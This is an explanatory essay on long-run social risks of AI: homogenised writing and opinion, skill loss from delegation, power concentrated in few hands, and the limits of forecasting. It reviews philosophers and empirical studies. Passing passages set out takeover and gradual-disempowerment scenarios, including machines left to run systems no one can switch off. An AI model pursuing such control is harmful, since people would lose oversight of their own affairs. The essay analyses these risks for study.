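# Long-run social risks of AI: loss of individuality, knowledge and power held by a few, and unpredictable effects

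## What are the three worries, and where do they come from?

The long-run social risks of artificial intelligence are the harms that its wide use could do to a society over decades, without any single disaster. Much of the writing on AI risk deals with sudden harms, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help or AI systems taking control away from people. An older and more diffuse set of concerns is about ordinary life once machines do much of a society's thinking. Three of these concerns recur: people may grow more alike and less able to run their own lives, knowledge and economic power may gather in a few hands, and the social results may be impossible to foresee.

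A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Agentic AI* acts on a person's behalf, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, contrasts such systems, which can run code, search the web and use other computer tools, with earlier models that could only generate text. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. None of the three worries requires an existential catastrophe, though a bad enough permanent change would count as one.

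### Three claims that could be false

The worry about individuality is that, over the next few decades, people's opinions, styles and plans of life will become less varied in societies where most people use AI for writing, advice and decisions, and that people will get worse at judging for themselves without it. The loss of variety could show up within a few years, since anyone can compare writing from before and after AI came into wide use. If the variety held steady, that would count against the first prediction. A loss of judgment might not show up until people who never worked without AI reach middle age. Evidence against it would be heavy users making decisions without AI as well as light users do.

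The worry about concentration is that a smaller group will hold more of the income, more of the power to decide how others live, and more of the knowledge of what the strongest systems are and what they have discovered. For income, the main measure to watch is the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The change could take a generation, and it could last far longer if those who gained from it kept their position. The prediction would be wrong if rival suppliers and cheap copies spread the technology widely and the labour share did not fall.

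The worry about unpredictability, unlike the other two, is about what people can know. The claim is that no method predicts AI's effects on society more than a few years ahead better than a crude guess. A record of specific social forecasts, made ten or twenty years ahead and right more often than simple trend lines, would refute it. Anyone who accepts this claim without limit has no grounds to be confident in the other two worries, that people will become alike and that wealth will concentrate. All three can be true together only if foresight fails by degrees, so that people can predict the direction of some near changes but not their combined effect over a century.

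### Being different and running one's own life

*Individuality* means having tastes, beliefs and plans that are one's own and that differ from other people's. *Autonomy* is the capacity to form one's own judgments and aims and to act on them. A person can lose one and keep the other. Suppose a woman keeps bees and holds unfashionable views on land tax. Her AI assistant learns her tastes and views and starts to plan her weeks, pick her books and answer her letters to suit them. After ten years, her tastes are still her own and her life is as unlike her neighbours' as ever, but she has lost her autonomy because she can no longer plan a week without help. Now suppose instead that she weighs the arguments and makes every decision herself, but everything she reads comes from the same model that supplies her neighbours. If she has reasoned her way to their hobbies and views after ten years, she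 has lost her individuality even though she still thinks for herself.

John Stuart Mill defended both individuality and variety in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that because people are fallible and nobody knows the best way to live, society should allow many "experiments of living" and see which turn out well. Few would improve on established practice, he wrote, but every improvement begins with someone departing from it. Mill credited Europe's progress to the many different paths it had taken, and he thought that schooling, better communications, commerce and the rule of public opinion were reducing that variety.

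His evidence is thin. His main example is China, which he thought had stood still for thousands of years after making its people alike. Few historians would accept that now. His forecast for England has also held up poorly. He thought that resistance had to begin at once or fail. Schooling and communications kept spreading, yet the country today allows far more ways of living, in religion and marriage for instance, than it did then. That is a reason to want measurements before believing that a new medium must make people more alike.

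Mill's case for self-direction does not depend on that history. He gave three reasons for not simply following custom. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. The custom may be sound but wrong for this person. And even where it is sound and suitable, following it merely because it is the custom does not exercise the mental powers, which, like the muscles, improve "only by being used". An AI adviser that takes the place of custom answers the objections about narrowness and fit if it has wide enough knowledge and knows its user well enough. It does not answer the objection about disuse, and a better adviser makes that problem worse because its user has less and less reason to disagree. Mill granted that a person might be steered along a good path without using any judgment, and asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. Someone who cares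 only about how lives turn out can dismiss that question, but it matters to those who count the exercise of judgment as part of a good life or who expect to need the ability later.

The political version is older still. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville described in 1840 a form of despotism he could not name. He pictured people who are equal and alike, each absorbed in private pleasures, under a power that is absolute, attentive and mild. It looks after their security, manages their main concerns and ends by sparing them "all the care of thinking". He thought the damage came from control over small matters, because people face it every day until they stop using their will, whereas obedience on a few great occasions leaves most of life alone. He argued that elections would not fix this, because people who have given up managing their own affairs will be bad at choosing who manages them.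 His remedies were local bodies, private associations, a free press and strong courts, some of which also give citizens practice in running their own affairs.

Tocqueville's guardian is a state, and its subjects cannot leave. A defender of AI assistants can fairly reply that users can switch an assistant off, and that Tocqueville objected most to forced obedience. The strength of this reply depends on how much the freedom to leave is worth to people who are no longer used to doing without the assistant. Tocqueville's account of human psychology suggests that this freedom is worth less than it seems, though he based that account on observation and long reflection, not data.

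### Who controls the machines

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, was more concerned with ownership than with habit. In *The Abolition of Man*, lectures he gave in 1943, he discussed the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. In peacetime anyone who can pay may use them, but the people who make them, sell them or permit their sale can refuse. Paying for them does not make the customer powerful, just as paying to be carried does not make a man strong. Lewis concluded that humanity's power over nature is a power that some people hold and may let others share. He added that public ownership changes who can refuse, but a government still has power over its people, and one nation over others.

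Lewis then argued that a generation able to shape its descendants through breeding and scientific education would leave them weaker than itself, however good the machines it left them, because it would have decided in advance how they were to use them. In the extreme case, "a few hundreds of men" would rule billions. Writers on AI now use the term *lock-in* for a state of society that keeps itself in place for a very long time and is very hard to reverse. Lewis thought that such rulers would have only impulse to guide them, because they would be manufacturing everyone's standards of right and wrong, including their own. This claim depends on his belief in objective values, and a reader can reject the claim and still accept his point about ownership.

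The point about ownership is weaker than it seems, though. Bakers can refuse to sell bread, but few people fear them. A supplier's power depends on how many suppliers there are, whether they act together and how hard it would be to do without them. These conditions vary by technology and over time, so analyzing the word "power" can't establish whether they hold for AI.

By 2000 the argument had reached the computer industry. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) quoted a long passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He had learned only on turning the page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, called the killings criminally insane but admitted that he saw some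 merit in the reasoning.

The passage supposes that machines come to do everything better than people, and then follows two branches:

- People let the machines decide, because the machines' decisions turn out better, until the whole system is too complex for anyone to run and switching it off would amount to suicide. Nobody seizes anything. Researchers now discuss a version of this drift as *gradual disempowerment*.
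- People keep control, but only of small things such as their own cars. A tiny elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. It may be murderous or kindly, and under the kindly sort people have comfort and hobbies but no freedom.

This argument goes beyond Lewis, whose factory owners still needed workers, by claiming that the elite would not depend on other people's labour. The reasoning is weakest here, because it assumes that automation will be complete and that people whose labour nobody needs will have no other influence over the elite, such as through votes or the law.

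*Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (The Register, 2000) pointed out that Joy worried most about technologies that copy themselves, although sensationalists had focused on the Kaczynski quotation. Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require knowledge but no rare materials, so individuals or small groups could do damage that once took a state. This fear of dangerous power in too many hands is close to the opposite of the elite scenario. Limiting the dangerous knowledge to a trusted few would reduce the risk Joy feared but increase the risk of control by an elite.

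### Where forecasts stop

Joy also argued that technology keeps surprising its makers because it enters systems with many interacting parts, where one change leads to others, especially when people are involved. For example, overuse of antibiotics bred resistant bacteria, and spraying with DDT bred resistant mosquitoes.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made a much stronger claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce minds greater than human ones, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds would speed up progress, including progress in making still greater minds, and past that point "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this, as "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable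 sooner and sooner.

Joy's argument depends only on complexity, so it applies to the AI people already use, but it shows that prediction is hard, not that it is hopeless. If Vinge's is right, prediction is hopeless, but only after superhuman intelligence arrives, which he conceded might never happen if, say, computer hardware stopped improving. His text, the best-known on unpredictability, also forecasts concentration before that point: automation would spread to higher and higher-level jobs, and truly productive work would belong to a smaller and more elite fraction of humanity.

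### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts long sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it maliciously. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added *structural risk*, which is harm that comes from how a technology changes incentives and institutions, without an accident or a malicious user. GovAI's summary mentions nuclear deterrence. AI could weaken deterrence by helping each side find the other's hidden missiles, which would give both more reason to fire first in a crisis even if every system worked as designed. Assessing structural risk therefore includes asking whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance, and whether it makes a competition look winner-take-all.

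Most of what the three worries describe is of this kind. A student who lets an assistant draft an essay does no harm, the company that sells the assistant breaks no rule, and the assistant works. If ten million students do the same and their essays become alike, there is still no defect to fix and no one to punish. The same is largely true when a firm automates because its rivals have. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah distinguished accidents from structural problems by whether someone is to blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

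The three worries do not fit the category of structural risk perfectly. A clique that used AI to take over a state would be misusing it, and a model that picked up an unplanned political slant would be an accident, even if the slant then spread through a whole population. Harms usually involve a mix of ill will, incompetence and bad incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The label is still useful for choosing remedies, since a better-built model or stricter checks on users would not stop the essays from converging.

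### The wider map

Researchers who surveyed the literature on AI's long-term effects sorted them into five areas: science, cooperation, power, epistemics (how a society produces information and decides what to believe) and values. They thought AI could have all of these effects before it matches people at everything. In most areas they found reasons for hope and for fear. Faster science could end diseases or make pathogens easier to engineer, and they could not say which would matter more. AI might help rivals reach agreements they can check, but the researchers saw more effort going into tools for conflict. On power, they described a loop in which data, computing power and talent increase a company's market share, which then brings it more of all three. They found little written on how AI could permanently reduce inequality. On values, they thought people might gain control over their future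 or lose it.

The worry about individuality falls under the survey's areas of epistemics and values. The worry about concentration falls mainly under power, but also under science, because whoever automates research first may own the results. Unpredictability has no area of its own, since in every area it is hard to tell whether the effects will be good or bad. The survey also raises a possibility at odds with homogenisation, the fall in variety across a group. AI that tailors persuasion to each listener could split a society into closed communities that barely talk to one another. People might then grow more alike within each community while the communities grow more different from each other, and measuring only the average person would miss this.

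The worries can make each other worse. If a few companies supply most of the advice, more people hear the same advice, and people who are out of practice at judging for themselves are less likely to notice how those companies use their position. If a few people hold power, the future depends on their characters, and Lewis thought the rulers he imagined would ultimately be driven by things like heredity, digestion and the weather. But the worries don't always go together. People who think alike may be easier to predict. The crowd beneath Tocqueville's guardian is uniform but fairly equal, and Mill believed that raising the low and lowering the high was itself making the English more alike. He thought they had been more varied in a less equal time, when different ranks and trades lived in what amounted to different worlds. Giving everyone free use of the same excellent assistant would narrow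 the gap in knowledge between rich and poor, but it might well make their tastes and opinions more alike.

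## Does AI make people think and write more alike?

AI can improve each person's work while making the work of the whole group less varied. This is hard to notice because a writer sees only their own draft, which looks fine, and not the thousands of others whose writers accepted the same opening line.

### How it could happen

For everyday use of AI to make people think and write more alike, many people have to consult the same few models, and each model has to give a narrow range of answers to questions that have many good ones. Different models also have to give similar answers, or the differences between them would offset the narrowness of each. People also have to adopt the models' suggestions, not just read them.

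The scale of use is not in doubt. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, a figure cited by Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*

A common explanation for narrow answers is that companies train models on human preferences. People rate or compare answers, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose people like three answers equally, but the reward model gives one a slightly higher score. Training repeatedly pushes the chatbot towards that answer, and the other two become rare.

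Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested part of this explanation in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item, and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores matched human opinion less well when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. Some of that drop is statistical, since almost any correlation weakens when the items are nearly equal in quality. The researchers did not show that preference training causes narrow answers, and they left open whether the original training data or some other part of the process is responsible.

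*Reactive Writers* (2026) examined people writing with an assistant that inserts opinionated suggestions into their text as they type. The writers shifted from searching their own memories for ideas to judging and developing the ideas on the screen. Even a writer who judges and develops those ideas carefully can still end up starting from the model's ideas.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose there are 20 equally likely story ideas, so two unaided writers match 5% of the time. Now suppose half of all writers take one of 3 ideas that a model offers, each equally often. Two writers picked at random have a one in four chance of both using the model, in which case they match a third of the time. Otherwise at least one chose freely from the 20, so they match 5% of the time. Overall, the chance of a match is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/20, or about 12%.

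All 3 of the model's ideas may be better than what the writers would have found alone, so each aided story may be better too, but the match rate still more than doubles. If everyone used the model, the rate would reach 33%. Competition between models reduces matches only if the models offer different ideas. If half of the aided writers switched to a rival model with 3 other ideas, the rate would fall to about 8%, but if the rival offered the same 3, it would stay at 12%.

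### Better stories, more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this trade-off. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

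Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which roughly measured how publishable a story was, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while high scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with software that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is a score for how closely their lists agree, with a maximum of 1 (or 100, if the researchers multiply by 100). Most studies in this field use some version of this method. On the 100-point scale, access to AI ideas brought a story 0.7 to 0.9 points closer to the average of the others in its group, which is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. Access to five ideas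 made the stories no more similar than access to one did, even though it improved them more.

The experiment is now old, and it used very short stories by people who were not professional writers. But it isolates the effect of the AI ideas because it randomly chose which writers received them. Doshi and Hauser compared the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but readers as a group get a narrower choice of stories.

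AI can also lead one group to write more like another. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to draft an email asking for leave. About half saw short suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food, and always Christmas for a festival.

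The average similarity between an Indian essay and an American one on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. AI moved Indian essays toward unaided American ones more than it moved American essays toward unaided Indian ones. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict a writer's country from the essay. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% when the writers had AI. On the leave emails, which contained no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Corrected grammar did not explain the change.

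These writers accepted only 12.3% of about 12,000 suggestions. Even so, AI text made up about half of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one, so we would expect the essays to become more alike. The statistical tests are less decisive than they look, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as separate pieces of evidence although only 118 people wrote them. Sushi, which no Indian chose without AI, appeared in three Indian essays written with AI, but that is too few to tell a change of taste from chance.

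The effect seems real but modest. *Doom Researching* (2026) quotes a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer that pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. The loss was larger when the task left less room for different answers.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues also found that the models themselves tend to give similar answers. They gave 25 models 100 real requests with no single right answer, 50 times each, at settings meant to allow varied answers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. A Chinese model and an American one both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case. The 25 models mostly compared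 time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2, but those answers were mostly about different subjects. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. It found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of all pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So answers to the same request do cluster, but much of their apparent similarity comes from sharing a subject.

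Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the claim that the metaphors formed just two groups, rivers and weavers. In a fresh sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river and the rest were scattered over dozens of other images. This corrects the original description, but the answers still show little variety. A better objection is that the original study included no human answers. Comparing time to a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, and human writers might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that most came from AI.

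According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found in 2024 that human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. Patel and colleagues describe a test that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. "Ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists.

Models from different providers do not seem to be giving more varied answers as more models are released. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and looked only at pairs from different providers. On a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between their answers (1 minus similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and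 colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They took one answer per model for each prompt and did not check whether changes in length or layout explain part of the trend.

### When AI adds variety

One large experiment, reported in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite effect. In it, 844 volunteers suggested 3,414 creative uses for a tyre, a shoe and other objects. Each person saw example ideas before answering. In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, some or many came from ChatGPT. Each new human idea then became an example for the people who followed, in chains of 20.

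Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas than the control groups, but not more creative ones. Among people who saw only human examples, ideas grew more alike as the chain went on, because each person drew on the last few ideas. AI examples seem to have interrupted this copying.

The earlier arithmetic shows why this is possible. Suppose the members of a group have copied one another until only two equally common ideas are left, so two randomly chosen members match half the time. If half the group then takes one of 3 new ideas from a model, the match rate falls to about 21%. A model can therefore make a group of imitators more varied, even though it makes independent thinkers more alike. AI's effect on a society depends partly on how much its members were already copying each other, and people copy each other a lot in real life.

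The experiment also differs from most because people only saw the AI's ideas, mixed in some conditions with human ones, and then had to write their own. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this kind of exposure may increase variety, while working directly with a chatbot reduces it. They point out that far more people may see AI text than produce it. But someone who asks an assistant for a draft is in the situation that Doshi and Hauser tested.

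How people prompt a model also affects how similar their writing becomes. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analysed 6,875 essays and found that AI help raised their quality and made their structure more alike. Depth of argument became more alike under two of the three prompt designs (scores of +0.47 and +0.52 on an index where positive numbers mean convergence), but more varied under the third with the same model (−0.89).

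Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the measured variety, and the most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 34%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, so some of the gain may be new wording for old ideas. Nobody checked whether the metaphors were good. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) recommends a related remedy, giving people AI partners with different characters.

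Jiang and colleagues list proposals to broaden models' training data or alter the training method. They favour work on training because it would not depend on users changing their prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the study did not test any such change, and that a provider can reword everyone's prompts at little cost, without users having to do anything.

The remedies look technically feasible, but it is less clear who has a reason to use them. A student wants a good essay and gains nothing from variety across the class. A company that trains its model to please each user separately also overlooks variety across users. The evidence on remedies is patchy too. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

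### When everyone relies on the same judgment

The loss described so far is of variety, which not everyone values. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sameness can also make decisions worse by anybody's standard. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), they studied employers who rank job candidates and can all adopt the same algorithm. This is an example of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system. They found that the average quality of hiring can fall even though the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

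An example with made-up numbers shows how. Two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same large pool, which contains one outstanding candidate. Each firm's recruiter spots her 60% of the time and otherwise ranks her last, and the recruiters make their mistakes independently. If the first firm misses her, the second may still find her, so one of them hires her 84% of the time.

Now a system comes on the market that spots her 80% of the time. If both firms use it, they work from the same list and both miss her whenever it does, so she is hired only 80% of the time. Each firm's chance of hiring her has fallen from 42% to 40%, but neither has a reason to switch back, because a firm that returned to its recruiter while the other kept the system would have only a 36% chance.

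This is another reason for Mill's "experiments of living", since people who try different things will at least make different mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan thought their result might extend to choosing songs or backing entrepreneurs. They also said that monoculture is not always harmful.

Later work suggests that the harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the shared system, and that a shared system can combine many independent judgments. In its comparisons, such a combined system did best, separate systems did almost as well, and an ordinary shared system did worst.

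That is a good answer when the judgments are independent. But if the combined models have learned from much the same data and make the same mistakes, adding more of them brings little new information. Jiang and colleagues warn of this problem when combining language models, and the trend Patel and colleagues found would make it worse.

### From similar text to similar minds

Most of this evidence is about text, so it doesn't by itself show that people are losing their individuality. A man who lets a model write his thank-you letters may sound like everyone else in them without becoming any less distinctive himself. To conclude that he is becoming more like other people, we would have to know that he absorbs what the model writes, that the effect lasts when he works alone, and that it extends to his opinions and plans as well as his phrasing.

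Older media and schools have made people more alike in some ways, but not in every way at once. Print helped standardise spelling and spread national languages, but it also spread rival religious doctrines that split Europe. French state schools taught standard French to every child and often punished those who spoke Breton or Occitan, and the regional languages declined. That loss of variety was deep and lasting, but it took compulsion and years of daily exposure to standard French in childhood. Britain had a single television broadcaster until 1955, so millions of people watched the same programmes, but audiences scattered as channels multiplied.

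AI resembles early broadcasting in having few suppliers and a huge audience. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that people who get their information from generative AI are more likely to meet the same account of a subject than people who use older methods. Unlike a broadcaster, a chatbot can fit its answer to each person, which should increase variety. But television viewers had to put their reactions into their own words, while an assistant often supplies the words that users send out under their own names. Adding channels made television more varied, but adding AI systems will help less if they give much the same answers.

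There is some evidence that the effect extends beyond writing. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its opinions. This would make a population more alike if all the popular models leaned the same way, and might divide it if they leaned different ways. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse play. The players improved, and their opening moves became less varied. They had presumably learned the moves and were choosing them unaided, since the rules of chess forbid such help during a game. Some of that loss of variety is simply learning, because a player who finds out that an opening is bad should drop it, but most questions about how to live have no comparable way to measure which answers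 are better.

The most direct test is a small study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), in which 61 students did creative tasks on seven consecutive days. Half of them used ChatGPT on days two to six, and everyone worked alone on the first and last days. The ChatGPT users' gain in creativity had largely vanished by day seven, but their answers remained more alike. When the students did one more task without ChatGPT on day 30, the average similarity score between answers was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others, although the two groups had started out level.

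Losing the benefit while keeping the sameness is consistent with the worry, but the study had only 61 students, so a few people with similar habits could have shifted the average. The preprint's tables are also inconsistent about whether the two groups still differed in novelty on day 30. The final task, thinking of uses for a sponge, was close to what the students had practised with ChatGPT all week, so they may have remembered a type of answer without changing in any wider way.

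Doshi and Hauser, Agarwal and colleagues, and Ashkinaze and colleagues measured what people wrote while they had access to AI or had its ideas in front of them, so their results can't show whether any effect lasts. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) explains that a proper test of lasting change in ability would need repeated measurements over a long period, some of them without AI or with a fixed model, to separate changes in the person from changes in the tool. Researchers could use the same design to track whether people's opinions and plans become more alike. They would also need a comparison group of people who rarely use AI, but such people are getting harder to find and may be unusual in other ways.

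## Does relying on AI weaken people's ability to decide for themselves?

People have always handed some decisions and tasks to others, such as letting doctors choose their medicines and accountants fill in their tax returns, and they mostly benefit. *Delegation* here means handing a decision or task to an AI system. It differs from the older kinds mainly in breadth, because one AI assistant can pick a person's job, plan her dinner and word her message to her ex-husband in the same afternoon.

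### The delegation argument

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI far more intelligent than people that always acts in their best interests, and argues that they would still lose their autonomy to it. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge puts someone's money and life choices under a guardian's control for their own good. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years, and went on touring the world during it. The reasoning comes down to four steps:

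1. AI advice becomes better than a person's own judgment in most areas of life.
2. Each act of delegation is then reasonable, because refusing the advice means accepting a worse result.
3. People who rarely make decisions get worse at making them.
4. Taking decisions back becomes costly, because people are out of practice and institutions have come to prefer the machine's decisions.

Krook also holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. Someone who rejects that claim could accept all four steps and still think the bargain is a good one.

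The claim about better advice is most convincing where everyone agrees on what "better" means. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and everyone wants fewer crashes. A choice of career or husband can't be scored this way, because the right answer depends on what the person wants, and the adviser has to learn most of that from the person. Krook's other evidence is AI's rising exam results, but a system can pass every medical exam without knowing whether a particular student would be happier giving up medicine.

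The evidence on personal matters so far gives this step little support. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites two randomised trials of sustained AI use. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being, though people in one of them readily followed the AI's personal advice.

So people may delegate even when it doesn't benefit them. FutureEd, an education think tank, reported on a draft study of 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu, who ran the experiment with colleagues, suspected that teachers were using AI in place of their own preparation, with very little interaction, and that the materials were not good enough as a result.

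A series of decisions to delegate may be unreasonable even when each one is reasonable. Suppose a manager's own decisions turn out well 70% of the time and an AI system's turn out well 80% of the time. If she checks its advice, catches half of its mistakes and never overrules it when it is right, 90% of her decisions turn out well. Suppose that after years of approving its advice with little scrutiny, she catches only one mistake in ten, and her unaided decisions turn out well only half the time. With the system, her success rate is now 82%. Her results are worse than before, yet she has a stronger reason to keep using the system, because it now adds 32 points to her unaided success rate, up from 20. If her skill had not declined, she would have stayed at 90%, so the argument depends heavily on whether skill decays.

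Some decisions are much harder to take back from AI than others. Someone who has let an app choose her music for years can start choosing again right away, but a hospital can't do the same with scans if none of its doctors has ever read one unaided. Krook expects institutions to make taking decisions back harder, and he imagines a car designed for safety that won't take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a wet night. Most people can still ignore an assistant, though, unlike a conservatorship, which a court imposes. Institutions also sometimes reverse course. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s. Concern that an enemy could interfere with GPS led it to bring the course back in 2015, which was possible because other people had kept up the skill.

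### When delegating is itself a free choice

Philosophers of autonomy distinguish how a person chooses from what the person chooses. On a *procedural* account, a choice is autonomous if the person reached it in the right way, for instance without being deceived and for reasons they would stand by on reflection. Krook draws on one such account, by Harry Frankfurt, for whom a free person has desires about their own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. On a *substantive* account, some choices, such as promising to obey someone else for life, are incompatible with autonomy however carefully a person makes them.

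Delegation can easily pass the procedural test. A woman who finds money dull might tell an AI system to invest her savings cautiously, avoid arms makers and report to her once a year. She has decided what matters to her and left the rest to something better at it. If she instead asked the system what she ought to care about and adopted the answer, she would be delegating that decision too.

Krook's objection is substantive, and he supports it with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that slaves were content, and almost everyone now sees why that would not have justified slavery even if true. But the comparison fits badly, because slaves never agreed to their position and could not leave it. Mill discussed a closer case in *On Liberty*, a man who sells himself into slavery. He thought the law was right not to enforce such a contract, and wrote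 that nobody should be "free not to be free". His reason was that people's choices are left alone to protect their freedom, and this choice would end it.

On Mill's reasoning, the problem is that the man can't change his mind. Delegating to an AI system remains autonomous as long as the person roughly understands the system's goals, can notice when it is going wrong and can take the decision back. A person can lose these abilities. The woman with the savings might have all three when she delegates and none twenty years later, without making any choice that looked foolish at the time.

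### What happens to skill

Research on skill covers two harms, failing to learn something and losing an ability one already had. The evidence for the first is much better.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known trial, with nearly 1,000 high school maths students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, one group practised with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another with a version that included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and other traditional resources. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the textbook group, but then scored 17% worse on a test they took without it. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more than the textbook group and did about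 as well on the test.

The trial is a few years old and used GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school maths, but that probably doesn't remove the problem. The researchers concluded that students had used the chatbot as a crutch, and a more reliable chatbot gives students even less reason to work through the maths themselves.

Something similar happened to working programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. It tested understanding of concepts, reading code and finding errors, the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. The AI group scored 17% lower, or about two grade points,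 and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant from the screen recordings. People who handed over the whole job finished quickest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. People who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. Those who kept asking it to fix their errors were the slowest and scored lowest, taking 31 minutes and averaging 24%. With 26 people spread over six patterns, each average comes from only a few engineers. They also chose their own approach, so the curious ones may have learned more whatever tool they had. The comparison between the two main groups is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to them at random. But it shows only that people learned less with the assistant in one short session, when they were told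 to work as fast as they could.

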